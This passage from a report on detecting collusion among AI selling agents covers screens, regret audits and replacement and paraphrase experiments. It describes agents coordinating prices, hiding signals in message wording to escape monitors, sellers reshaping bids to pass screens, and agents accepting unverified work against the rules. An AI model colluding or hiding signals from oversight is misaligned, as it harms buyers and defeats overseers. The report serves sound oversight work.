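where the reserve price is the most the government would pay. A negative Δ means that the firm won. In the city auctions, half of the losing bids had a Δ between 0 and 2 percent, yet very few lay right beside zero. Winners seldom won narrowly.

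A winning bid with no close rival is odd because the winner could have asked for more. Chassang and colleagues base a test on this idea. If a firm raised all its bids by 1 percent, it should lose at least about 1 percent of its wins. If it would lose fewer, it could take in more money while doing less work, so a firm bidding in its own interest would have raised its bids already. In parts of the data, firms would have lost almost no wins by raising their bids slightly. Cutting bids by 2 percent also looked attractive because it would have more than quadrupled the number of wins.

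The Japanese authorities had investigated four groups of firms in the national data. In three of the groups, the gap around zero disappeared after the investigation. The fourth group, makers of prestressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seems to have kept colluding for some time.

The overseer should adapt the test to count every lost sale, including those to homeowners who walk away. B's offer of 9,400 pounds is 2,600 below the next one, so B could raise it by 1 percent without losing a sale to A or C. But B could still lose the homeowner, whose limit is about 10,000 pounds. Suppose 60 percent of homeowners accept at 9,400 pounds and only 58 percent at 9,494. The increase would then cut B's average profit from 2,040 pounds to about 2,027, which gives B a good reason not to raise its price. B may therefore pass the adapted test even if it coordinates with A and C, whose high prices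 are harder to justify.

#### Losing offers that ignore costs

A harsh agent that doesn't expect to sell need not estimate the job's cost. Porter and Zona (1993) applied this idea to American highway contracts in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*. Several members of a bidding ring would bid for the same job, one seriously and the others with phony higher bids. Both the bids of firms outside the ring and the ranking of those bids were related to measures of cost, but the ranking of the ring's higher bids was not.

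On the heating marketplace, an overseer could take all the homes where A and C both lost and use travel distance and workload to estimate which installer had the higher cost. That installer should usually have made the higher offer. If it did so only about half the time, the losing offers were unrelated to costs. A would also look suspicious if it quoted about 12,000 pounds for both a small flat and a large house.

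This pattern can have innocent causes. A may work from a fixed price list, or its model may be poor at turning costs into prices. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, add that an honest firm can fail the test because it bids against a cartel. If D knows that A, B and C never go below 9,400, it will base its price more on theirs and less on its own costs. The overseer could then flag D, the only seller outside the scheme.

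### Do two agents' offers depend on each other?

The screens described so far measure the shape of a set of offers. Bajari and Ye (2003) proposed two more direct tests, which allow honest bidders to differ in location, spare capacity and knowledge of local rules.

Conditional independence means that once the overseer has allowed for costs, one seller's offer should not help predict another's. Exchangeability means that sellers respond to costs in the same way, so two sellers who swapped costs would also swap offers.

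Exchangeability is a poor standard for AI agents. A Qwen agent and a GPT agent may respond quite differently to the same costs just because they are different models, so the test is fair only between agents with similar models and instructions. The test can also go wrong among human firms. Ortner and colleagues point out that a cartel could bid in a way that makes an honest rival's response to costs look abnormal.

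Testing for conditional independence is more promising. For each agent, the overseer fits a linear regression that predicts its offers from house size, distance and season. If the regression predicts 11,800 pounds for A and A quotes 12,300, the unexplained part of the offer is 500 pounds. The overseer then correlates A's unexplained parts with B's across all the homes where both made an offer.

Suppose that the correlation is −0.45 over 60 homes. A standard formula turns this into a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the result lies from zero:

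z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) × √(n − 3),

where r is the correlation and n the number of homes. For r = −0.45 and n = 60, the size of z is 0.485 × 7.55, or about 3.7. Chance alone would produce a correlation this far from zero less than once in a thousand tries.

The minus sign means that when A quotes unusually high, B quotes unusually low. Common causes mostly produce a positive correlation. If both agents add 500 pounds because the description includes "listed building", or if copper becomes more expensive, the unexplained parts of their quotes rise together. An independent B that sees a high quote from A would also tend to raise its own price, since it has more room. We would therefore expect a negative correlation from agents that take turns being harsh.

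The correlation can still have an innocent cause. Installer A may specialise in heat pumps and B in gas boilers, so that a house with a large garden is cheap for A and awkward for B. A may also be busy in the weeks when B is idle. Recording the type of system and each installer's workload would let the overseer include these in the prediction and check whether the correlation remains.

The test can also miss coordination when the agents keep fixed roles. If A is always harsh and B always mild, the line fitted to each agent's own offers accounts for the difference, and the unexplained parts may show no correlation. The test's record with human firms is also uneven. Wallimann and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Imhof in which Bajari and Ye's tests missed too many colluding pairs in the Ticino road-building cartel.

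#### Mutual information

A correlation measures only how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information Theoretic Approach to Detect Collusion in Multi-Agent Games*, proposed mutual information between players' actions as a sign of collusion and tried it on games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors. Mutual information measures how much the action of one player reduces uncertainty about the action of another. Its formula is

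I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where p(x, y) is the share of cases in which one player does x and the other does y, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares for each player separately. It is zero if the two are independent.

For instance, an overseer could label each offer from A and B as high or low by that agent's own standards, so that each agent's offers are high in half of the 60 homes. If the offers were independent, both would be high in about 15 homes. Suppose both are high in only 6, both are low in 6, only A's is high in 24, and only B's is high in 24. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. Independent agents would average about 0.01 bits over 60 homes, because small samples tend to show some accidental pattern.

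In this example, the correlation would have shown the same thing. Mutual information is more useful for categories with no natural order, such as whether B's opening message is sympathetic, apologetic or neutral after A has set a deadline. It needs more data as the number of categories grows. It also has no sign, so it cannot distinguish agents that move in opposite directions from agents that move together because of a shared model.

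### Fixed roles and their order

If agent A always plays the bad cop and agent B the good cop, the order in which they speak may reveal the tactic. Brodt and Tuchinsky found that good-cop/bad-cop worked only when the harsh party went first, so if the agents are using it, A should speak before B more often than expected by chance.

Suppose A quotes before B in 43 of 60 homes. If the order were a coin toss, A would come first in 30 homes on average, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.9. The observed 43 is 13 above that average, or about 3.4 standard deviations. A fair coin would give 43 or more heads in about one of every 1,900 sets of 60 tosses.

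The overseer has to decide which agent is harsh before looking at the order of the quotes. Otherwise, ordinary competition can produce the same pattern of a harsh quote followed by a milder one. If B can see A's quote and undercuts it, the higher price always comes first, and A looks harsh only because it quoted first. It is safer to judge harshness from other homes, where the agents quoted without seeing each other's prices.

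Rejecting a coin toss as the explanation doesn't show that anyone arranged the order, because A may just reply faster. To check, the overseer pairs A's 60 recorded reply times with B's 60 at random and counts how often A comes first. If A comes first in about 43 of the random pairs, its speed accounts for the pattern. If it comes first in only 32, B must have replied late on the same homes where A was late, as if it had been waiting for A. A homeowner who wrote to both installers at midnight could also delay both replies, so if an installer's agent depends on office staff, the clock should start when its office opens.

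Sellers also have an innocent reason to wait when a marketplace displays all quotes, because any seller gains by going last. That reason largely disappears when quotes are private, which makes it much harder to explain why B waits for A.

#### Plotting one agent against another

In *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging*, Huber and Imhof (2021) developed a plot that shows which firm bids high. They rescale the bids in each tender so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then plot one firm's rescaled bids against those of the firms it meets. In the role-playing set, B is at 0, A at 0.9 and C at 1. The points for competing firms scatter over the whole square, whereas those for colluding firms leave empty the corner where both bids would be low. If two agents kept fixed roles, nearly all their points would fall in one place, with A high and B low.

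Huber and Imhof trained an image-recognition neural network that classified about 90 percent of such plots correctly when the training and test plots came from the same country, either Japan or Switzerland. Accuracy was 85 to 86 percent when they trained it on Japanese plots and tested it on Swiss ones, and 79 percent when they did the reverse. A network trained on road builders probably would not work on AI agents without new training. The plot is still useful to a human reader, but an installer of expensive equipment will also sit near the top on every home, even without colluding.

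#### Taking turns

Installers can also swap roles, so that A makes the sale this week and B the next. Honest sellers may alternate too, because an installer that has just won three jobs is busy and quotes high. In *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021) separate the two explanations by looking only at auctions in which the winning and losing bids are very close.

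An honest bidder doesn't know its rival's exact bid, so when two bids almost tie, luck decides which is lower. Workload may explain why installer A quotes more than installer B, but it can't explain why A loses nearly every close contest in the weeks after a win. If the less busy installer won 24 of 30 near ties, the overseer would have good reason to suspect that the bidders were taking turns to win. This reasoning fails where quotes are public, because an agent can then see its rival's bid and choose to undercut it by 10 pounds.

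### When the sellers know the screens

These screens may seem easy to defeat. In the example, A can pass both by changing its quote from 12,000 to 10,600, while B's price stays the same. The offers are then 9,400, 10,600 and 12,300, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 14 percent and a gap ratio of 1.0.

Firms have changed their bids after learning how a screen works. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, identified 242 Japanese construction firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. They wrote to a random subset, explaining the test and telling each firm that it had failed. These firms then passed the test, while the others kept failing it. But the notified firms' bid levels did not change significantly, more of their bids were too high to have any chance of winning, and a different test still indicated collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi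 conclude that the firms had hidden the evidence and continued colluding, and they advise regulators to be careful about what they disclose.

Adaptation may even explain the isolated winning bids in Japan. Ortner and colleagues suggest that cartels kept their bids apart because authorities look for bids that are close together. They found few close bids in about 400 auctions in the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier work had pointed to collusion. If so, avoiding one screen created a pattern that another could detect. Wallimann and Sticher add that beating a screen takes more communication, which leaves more evidence. This is less reassuring for AI agents, since a common owner could give them all new instructions in one sentence.

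#### How a bad screen can help a cartel

A badly chosen screen can be worse than none. Ortner and colleagues show this with a test for sudden price changes, which authorities sometimes treat as a sign that a cartel has formed or collapsed. The heating case gives a similar result. In the earlier calculation, the three installers could hold a price of 9,500 pounds only if each gave future profit a weight of at least 0.79. If the weight is 0.7, holding the price is worth about 2,330 pounds to B and undercutting is worth about 2,820, so B undercuts and the high price collapses.

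Now the overseer announces that it will penalise every installer in a group whose prices suddenly fall. If B undercuts, the price war that follows will trigger the penalty. B will hold its price if its expected penalty is more than about 490 pounds, so the overseer's policy gives the installers the punishment for undercutting that they lacked.

#### Tests that an independent seller can pass

As a remedy, Ortner and colleagues propose what they call safe tests. A test is safe if a firm that bids in its own best interest passes with a probability that approaches one as the data grow, whatever the other firms do. A cartel cannot use such a test to threaten a member that wants to leave, because the member can pass by competing. Honest firms are also very unlikely to fail it when there is enough data.

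Ortner and colleagues prove that, with enough data, safe tests do not significantly widen the range of schemes cartels can sustain. They accept that surviving cartels will learn to pass the tests, but passing can cost money. In their example, two firms with equal costs would profit most by both bidding the highest permitted price. A safe test for near ties forces them to bid lower some of the time, which reduces their profit from colluding. Firms that were only just patient enough to collude can then no longer sustain the scheme.

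An overseer can also combine a safe test with an unsafe one, and the combination is still safe if the overseer investigates only groups that fail both. For example, it could use low variation as a quick first filter and then apply Chassang and colleagues' test of whether a seller could have raised its price without losing sales.

Two of the assumptions behind safe tests fit AI agents badly. One, used in the test for near ties, is that preparing a bid costs money. A firm that spends 200 pounds on a bid will make it only if it expects to earn at least that much, so a small price cut is worthwhile if it helps win the contract. By Ortner and colleagues' formula, the firm should lose by less than 20 pounds in at most 20 / 200, or 10 percent, of cases. An AI agent can produce a quote for pennies, which raises the limit above 100 percent, so no number of near ties could exceed it.

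The other assumption is that an honest seller bargains well. Language models often don't, and an agent that misses an obvious chance to raise its price will fail a safe test without coordinating with anyone. Chassang and colleagues say that a failure does not necessarily mean collusion. Before using such a test on a marketplace, an overseer should try it on agents running the same model that have no contact with one another, and drop the test if those agents fail it.

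## Testing whether each agent's behaviour makes sense on its own

Chassang and colleagues test whether a seller could have gained by changing all its prices by the same percentage. A more general test is whether an agent could have gained by replacing any of its prices with any other. If A keeps asking for 12,000 pounds when 9,000 would have earned its installer far more, either A bargains badly or something other than its own sales explains the price. An overseer can look for such cases in an agent's records. It can also run experiments that change what the agents see or whom they deal with.

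### An audit that needs only one agent's records

Hartline and colleagues base their audit on the principle that a seller is not colluding if it responds nearly as well as it can to its market, whatever the other sellers do. The auditor can therefore examine one seller at a time without reading the agent's code. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) favours this kind of regulation because it protects firms' intellectual property and leaves them free to improve their algorithms.

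The audit starts from the seller's payoff. If an agent quotes price p in encounter t, its expected payoff is

u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p),

where c is the seller's cost and x_t(p) is the chance of a sale at that price, given what the other sellers charge.

The auditor then looks for a rule σ that would have improved on the agent's prices. A rule might turn every quote of 12,000 into 9,000 and leave all other quotes alone. The agent's calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, is the average gain per encounter from the best such rule:

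R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)],

where p_t is the price the agent actually quoted and T is the number of encounters. An agent that is still learning will have some regret, but a good one's regret approaches zero as T grows.

A weaker test would compare the agent's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller can pass it. In their two-seller market, the first seller has a cost of 0.1 and can recognise buyers who value both goods at 0.5 or less. She charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as her rival. No single price would have earned her more, because one price cannot suit both groups. But she would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever she charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

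The weaker test can fail even when no seller has private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller leads a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm into high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and both would pass the weaker test.

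### A harsh agent that fails and a mild agent that passes

Suppose each sale costs agent A 6,000 pounds. A asks for 12,000 pounds in 100 encounters and sells twice, so it earns an average of 0.02 × 6,000 = 120 pounds per encounter. At 9,000 pounds it would have sold 30 times and earned an average of 0.30 × 3,000 = 900 pounds. Its regret is therefore at least 780 pounds per encounter.

The overseer doesn't know A's cost, so it has to ask which costs would justify the high price. Asking for 12,000 is better than asking for 9,000 only if

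0.02 × (12,000 − c) > 0.30 × (9,000 − c),

which requires a cost above about 8,786 pounds. Hartline and colleagues deal with unknown costs by setting a range of believable ones and using whichever gives the seller the lowest regret. If the overseer accepts costs of up to 7,000 pounds, A's regret is still at least 500 pounds per encounter. If it accepts costs of up to 9,000, this comparison no longer counts against A. A fully booked installer might really have such a cost.

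B can pass the same audit. Suppose B asks for 9,500 pounds after A and C have quoted their high prices, and 80 percent of homeowners accept, so B earns 2,800 pounds per encounter on average. Lowering its price to 9,000 would earn more only if over 93 percent accepted, and raising it to 10,000 would earn more only if over 70 percent did. If neither condition holds, B is responding well to its rivals' prices, even if it helped to arrange them. An overseer that audits only the agent that makes the sales will miss the tactic.

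Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for two sellers that post prices in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. One seller uses a learning algorithm with no calibrated regret. The other draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to its rival, so it cannot make threats. Prices can still stay far above the competitive level, at about 74 percent of the monopoly price or more in their numerical results. Both sellers profit, and neither would gain by switching to another algorithm.

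The seller with fixed prices has regret, and Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch that seller. Both sides agree that high prices can survive if only one of the two sellers passes the audit. In the heating case, the overseer has to audit A and C as well as B, and the agents that almost never sell may be the most informative to audit.

### Estimating what another price would have earned

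The figure of 30 sales at 9,000 pounds has to come from somewhere. If A has only ever asked for 12,000, its records contain no direct evidence of what would have happened at 9,000. The original audit therefore requires the agent to give every price some probability, draw its quote at random from those probabilities, and record both. The auditor estimates the chance of a sale as

x̂_t(p) = x_t(p) / π_t(p) if p was the price quoted, and 0 otherwise,

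where π_t(p) is the probability the agent gave to that price. Suppose A quotes 9,000 pounds with a probability of 2 percent in each of 5,000 encounters. It quotes this price about 100 times and sells 30 times. Each sale counts as 1 / 0.02 = 50 sales, which gives 1,500 out of 5,000, or 30 percent. The weights correct for the fact that an agent may favour different prices at different times.

Hartline and colleagues show that a seller can make almost any good algorithm auditable by sometimes replacing its choice with a random price. With eight possible prices and a minimum probability of 2 percent for each, 16 percent of quotes would be random. Homeowners would occasionally get a very low or very high price, and installers may object to both.

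The 2025 refinement drops the requirement to use every price. For a price the agent never uses, the auditor assumes the highest chance of a sale that fits the records. Since raising a price shouldn't attract more buyers, this is the chance at the nearest lower price the agent did use. If the agent used no lower price, the auditor assumes everyone would have bought. The regret calculated from these assumptions is the agent's pessimistic regret. An agent that always asks for 12,000 would fail, because the auditor would assume every homeowner would have paid 11,000.

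An honest seller with one fixed price would fail too. If B always asks for 9,500 and 80 percent accept, the auditor cannot rule out that 80 percent would also have paid 13,000. The audit places the burden of proof on the seller, so a failure may show only that the agent never tried other prices. A marketplace might reasonably make passing a condition of entry, but it should not treat every failure as a finding of coordination.

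Language models don't normally output a probability for each price, but an overseer with access to an agent's prompt could estimate these probabilities by running the same model on it many times and counting how often each price appears. The refinement also lets the auditor use the frequency of each price within a period, provided the agent changes its behaviour slowly.

#### How much data the audit takes

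The audit passes a seller only if its estimated regret plus a margin for error is at most 2r, where r is the regret that the regulator is willing to tolerate. The number of encounters that guarantees a reliable result is

T = 2 ln(2k² / α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1 / π_min + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, p_max the highest of them, π_min the smallest probability the agent gives to any price, and α the permitted chance of error. Suppose the heating marketplace allows eight prices up to 13,000 pounds, tolerates a regret of 300 pounds, permits a 5 percent chance of error and requires a minimum probability of 2 percent. The formula then gives about 4.9 billion encounters. Britain does not have that many homes.

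Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is large and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent transactions. But the formula covers every possible replacement rule and the worst possible market, while an overseer may need to test only one comparison chosen in advance. If A quotes 9,000 pounds to 100 randomly chosen homeowners and 30 accept, the 95 percent confidence interval for the acceptance rate is about 21 to 39 percent. A would then earn between 630 and 1,170 pounds per encounter at that price, far more than the 120 it earns at 12,000. A few hundred encounters can therefore reveal a gap as large as A's, although they don't provide the general guarantee.

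### How an unknown cost can hide a high price

As the earlier two-seller example showed, colluding sellers can look like honest ones with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues tested how much this weakens the audit, using two Q-learning sellers in the same market. Over a million rounds, the sellers usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the audit would flag the seller if the regulator knew its true cost, but pass it if the regulator considered a cost of 0.3 believable.

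The programs in this simulation used the true costs, so nobody lied about them. More data would not solve the problem, because the regret at the wrong cost kept falling throughout the simulation. The regulator has to use other sources to narrow the range of possible costs. Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring vendors of pricing software to log the costs their customers enter. On a heating marketplace, equipment prices and typical working hours would also help.

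### Where the audit fits bargaining badly

The audit treats each encounter as one quote followed by a sale or a refusal. In haggling, an agent that opens at 12,000 may intend to come down to 9,500, so replacing the opening price changes every offer that follows. The overseer could audit only final offers, but it would ignore the opening offer's anchoring effect. It could also treat an approach to bargaining, such as "open at 12,000 and concede slowly", as a single choice and compare approaches, but the agent would have to try each one often enough for the comparison to be reliable.

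A seller's costs also vary from one encounter to the next, although the audit assumes they stay the same. A quote of 12,000 pounds may be excessive for a small flat but cheap for a large old house. An overseer can group similar homes or replace each price with its margin over an estimated cost. Grouping leaves fewer encounters in each test, and estimating costs adds a source of error.

The audit can miss tacit coordination if rivals respond within the same encounter. In the earlier calculation, B earned an average of 700 pounds per encounter when all three agents asked for 9,500. Suppose B drops to 8,500, and A and C match it before the homeowner decides. Even if acceptance rises from 60 to 80 percent, B still makes only a third of the sales and earns an average of 0.267 × 2,500, or about 667 pounds. B's records would show that it earns less at a lower price, so the audit would find no regret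 from keeping its price high. In the simulated markets, rivals could respond only in the next round, so undercutting paid off at first and a seller that declined to undercut had regret.

Poor bargaining causes errors in the other direction. Hartline and colleagues argue that a regulator loses nothing by forbidding algorithms that fail to optimise, since good ones are available and a profit-seeking seller should want one. That argument reasonably supports a rule about which software sellers may use, but it is less helpful to an overseer deciding whether three installers coordinated, because an agent may fail the test only because its model is poor.

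#### Coordination that only a comparison can show

Some forms of coordination leave each agent's own prices looking normal. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) studies auctions in which the agents are buyers, but the idea also applies to sellers. Suppose A's and B's quotes are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 7,000 and 10,000 pounds. If the two are independent, the lower quote averages 8,000. If both agents derive their quotes from the same hidden random number and always quote the same price, it averages 8,500. A homeowner who takes the lower quote therefore pays 500 pounds more on average when the agents coordinate, but each agent's prices have the same distribution in both cases. A test that uses only one agent's prices is no more likely to flag the coordinating agents than the independent ones, however much data it has.

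The regret audit accounts for how rivals affect sales, but it too may miss this conduct. Even honest agents have some regret, because their offers vary for no good reason. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, coordination did not raise regret above this level, so an audit lenient enough to pass honest but erratic agents also passed coordinated ones. This result depends on honest agents being that erratic, which is plausible for language models but may not hold in every market.

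An overseer can find such dependence by comparing agents with one another, but must then explain its cause. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of bids from auctions on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and found that bids from ordinary pairs of bidders were closely correlated. To keep its false alarm rate at 5 percent, a screen could flag only pairs with correlations above a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data.

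Competent learning can also make one agent's choices depend on another's. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that in some games a player that learns well from a gradually changing opponent cannot avoid creating useful correlations. Its choices follow the opponent's, and it earns more than any fixed choice would have. The proof uses games built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real markets. But it is a good reason not to treat every link between two agents' prices as collusion.

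### Changing what the agents see and whom they meet

Experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the same records. If B waits for A's quote because B's office opens later, then changing the order in which the marketplace contacts them should not affect B's price. The table shows what each explanation predicts for five experiments.

| Experiment | Independence | Common cause | Tacit coordination | Explicit agreement | Common control |
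|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test buyers report the same quote from a partner or an outsider | Same response to both | Same response to both, and agents respond alike | Agent undercuts only the outsider | Agent undercuts only the outsider | Agent undercuts only the outsider |
| Random order of contact, with private quotes | No effect on first offers | No effect on first offers | Little effect unless the buyer reveals quotes | Mild agent stalls, or roles change with the order | Mild agent stalls, or roles change with the order |
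| Hiding one agent's offers from another | Less undercutting, so prices may rise | Similarity remains | High prices weaken over time | High prices remain | High prices remain |
| Replacing one agent with a fresh one | Others respond only to the newcomer's offers | A newcomer on the same model behaves alike | Pattern breaks, then may return | Pattern breaks unless the newcomer joins | Pattern breaks unless the owner reassigns the roles |
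| Running each agent alone | Behaviour remains | Similarity remains | Pattern fades without memory of the rivals | Pattern fades without memory or messages | Pattern remains if the owner wrote it into the instructions |

These are tendencies, and a group can combine several explanations. Three agents on one model may first coordinate tacitly and later start exchanging messages.

#### Test buyers with a script

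Real homeowners differ in what they reveal and how hard they bargain, so agents' responses to them are difficult to compare. Trained test buyers can follow the same script with every agent. *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (Siegelman and Ayres, 1995) used this method in more than 300 paired visits to car dealers. The dealers quoted significantly lower prices to white men than to Black or female buyers who bargained in the same way. The data didn't strongly support any single explanation for the difference.

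An overseer could have test buyers tell B that they hold a quote of 9,000 pounds. Half of them, chosen at random, say it comes from A, and the rest say it comes from D, an installer outside the suspected group. If A and D offer equally good work, an independent B should respond to both quotes in the same way. If B undercuts D but not A, it is not treating A as a rival.

The test buyers could also give A a distinctive figure, such as a budget of 9,870 pounds, and tell nobody else. If B then mentions it, the information has travelled from A to B. The agents could have exchanged messages or have a common owner, but both installers could also be renting the same customer database. The overseer would need to rule out a shared database before concluding that the agents had an agreement. If B never mentions the figure, that is only weak evidence against coordination, because a coordinating agent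 may deliberately avoid repeating it.

#### Random order of contact

The marketplace can send the homeowner's request to the three agents one at a time, in random order, and wait for each quote before contacting the next agent. This rules out differences in reply speed as an explanation. If B's first offer depends on whether A has already quoted, even though quotes are private and the buyer has revealed nothing, some other link must exist. B might also stall when the marketplace contacts it first, or A and B might swap roles so that whoever goes first is harsh.

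The same experiment can measure how the agents' order affects homeowners. If 80 percent of homeowners accept B's price when A has gone first and 60 percent accept it otherwise, A's harshness helps B. But an independent A with an unusually high price could have the same effect, so the difference alone doesn't show that anybody planned it. The experiment would fill part of the gap in the evidence on human buyers, and the overseer could use it to estimate how much harm the order causes.

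#### Hiding offers

Hiding the agents' quotes from each other can raise or lower prices, depending on how the agents are linked. Independent agents can no longer see and undercut each other's quotes, so their prices may rise. Tacitly coordinating agents can no longer detect a partner's price cut, so their high prices should become harder to sustain. If prices fall after the marketplace hides the quotes, tacit coordination is a good explanation. If prices don't change, the agents may be exchanging messages or serving one owner, or they may never have used the quotes.

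The overseer must give the agents time to react. An agent with a record of hundreds of earlier homes may keep its old price for a while after the quotes disappear. If the marketplace hides the quotes for every second home, the agent may also apply what it learns from one group of homes to the other. Hiding them for whole regions or for several weeks at a time is better, but homes in the same region and period may resemble one another and so provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated homes. Homeowners can also undo the experiment by telling B what A has quoted.

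#### How many encounters an experiment needs

An experiment that is too small may find nothing even if the agents coordinate. The chance of detecting an effect that really exists is known as the test's power, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. For a correlation r between two agents' unexplained prices, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the required number of encounters is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / (½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)))]² + 3.

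For r = 0.3, the denominator is about 0.31, so n is about 9.05² + 3, or 85 encounters.

Weaker correlations take far more encounters to detect. Xu and colleagues ran twenty models from nineteen developers, each with three different prompts, in simulated auctions. After they controlled for the features of each order, bids correlated at 0.053 between agents on the same model and at almost zero between agents on different models. Detecting a correlation of 0.053 would take about 2,800 encounters. A test in a marketplace with a few hundred homes would therefore probably miss a common cause with an effect this small, but it could detect the much stronger dependence that fixed roles might produce.

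Suppose B's prices for similar homes have a standard deviation of 800 pounds, and the overseer wants to detect a 400-pound change in B's average price when it hides A's quotes. The overseer needs 2 × 2.8² × (800 / 400)², or about 63 homes with the quotes visible and 63 with them hidden. To detect a rise in acceptance from 60 to 80 percent, it needs about 79 homeowners in each group. All these figures apply only if encounters are independent of one another, so an experiment that assigns whole regions or weeks to each group would need more encounters.

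### Replacing an agent or wiping its memory

If A and B coordinate because of what they have learned about each other, replacing A with an agent that has never dealt with B should disrupt the coordination. This test works on simple learning programs. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) paired Q-learning sellers that had trained with different partners. Collusion broke down, and the sellers charged competitive prices.

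Language models can carry the habit over to a new partner. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that checked each other's work, with no bargaining, prices or buyers. Each agent examined a short program for errors, then accepted or rejected its partner's answer. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but the logs were far too long to fit in the agents' 200-character messages, so every acceptance broke the rules. Agents still earned points for correctly judging whether their partner's answer was right, which usually favoured accepting it.

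Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. After a pair had two such episodes, he saved its history and continued it under different conditions. He used 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
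| Reward stopped, and agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Past messages removed, reward stopped | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing one agent without a reward produced no collusion because the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still accepted it in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its decisions. With the reward in place, collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. Pairs of fresh agents colluded that quickly in only 2 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. All the DeepSeek pairs colluded again, but all the fresh DeepSeek pairs also colluded. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model.

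An overseer who replaces A should therefore expect B to keep its old habits for a while. If B still asks for 9,500 beside a newcomer that competes, this doesn't prove that B was independent. The overseer should continue the experiment long enough to see whether the newcomer adopts the high price too. It should also compare the group with one of only fresh agents, because some models reach high prices quickly without an experienced partner.

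Wiping the memories of both agents gives a clearer result. If the pattern disappears, it depended on their shared past. If it remains, the more likely cause is a common model, an owner's instructions or a goal that each agent pursues independently. The overseer has to wipe everything, because deleting only part of the record often left collusion in place in Cahyono's experiment. Cahyono's agents kept a full transcript, but real agents may also store summaries or customer notes outside the conversation.

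Cahyono also tried the method in a market with two price-setting sellers. Three of five markets reached the price range he had defined as collusive. Replacing one seller moved prices out of that range in 21 of 30 periods, but mainly because the fresh sellers opened even higher, above the monopoly price. An overseer who counted any change as the end of coordination would have misread this result. Anyone applying the method to bargaining therefore needs to know what fresh agents charge when they meet one another before replacing an agent.

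#### Replaying a conversation with an outsider

An overseer can also replace an agent after the event with a fresh copy of the same model, given the agent's recorded prompt. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) used this method to find secret codes. In the paper's simulated market, one seller's public messages began with S when its partner should hold its price and with L when the partner should lower it. To anyone else, the messages looked like ordinary remarks about the market.

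The test rewords each message without changing its meaning and measures how much this changes the listener's decision. For the shares p(a) and q(a) of replies that choose action a before and after the rewording, the change is

D = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

which runs from 0 to 1. Denamganaï then subtracts the change for an outsider, a copy of the partner's model without its private instructions or notes. The difference was 0.59 when the partner knew the code. It was close to zero when nobody colluded and when two sellers shared a bonus but had no code.

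In the heating case, the overseer could replay B's conversations after rewording A's messages. If B's price changes and an outsider's does not, B has probably reacted to something hidden in the wording. Because the rewording preserves the meaning, the test would miss a code that depends on what A says, such as mentioning copper prices when B should hold firm. It also cannot detect tacit coordination or common control without messages. Denamganaï wrote the code and the speaker's messages himself, so the experiment shows that the test can catch a known type of code but leaves open whether it would catch one that agents invented.

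### Running each agent alone

In the last experiment, the overseer tests each agent outside the market, using invented homeowners and scripted rival quotes. A, B and C get the same house, budget and sequence of replies. If all three still open at 9,500 and use the same phrases, contact between them is not needed to explain the similarity. If A is still harsh and B still mild, the cause must lie in their models, memories or instructions. Their owners may have chosen those instructions separately, or one owner may have written both sets. The overseer would need ownership records to find out which.

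A scripted rival can also cut its price to see how the agent reacts. Eschenbaum and Meylahn test the reactions of pricing programs systematically. They freeze two programs so that neither can learn, then work out what each would charge after every possible combination of last prices. They draw an arrow from each combination to the one that would follow it. In a competitive example with three possible prices, all nine combinations lead straight to the low price. In collusive examples, most combinations lead first to a low punishment price and then back to the high one.

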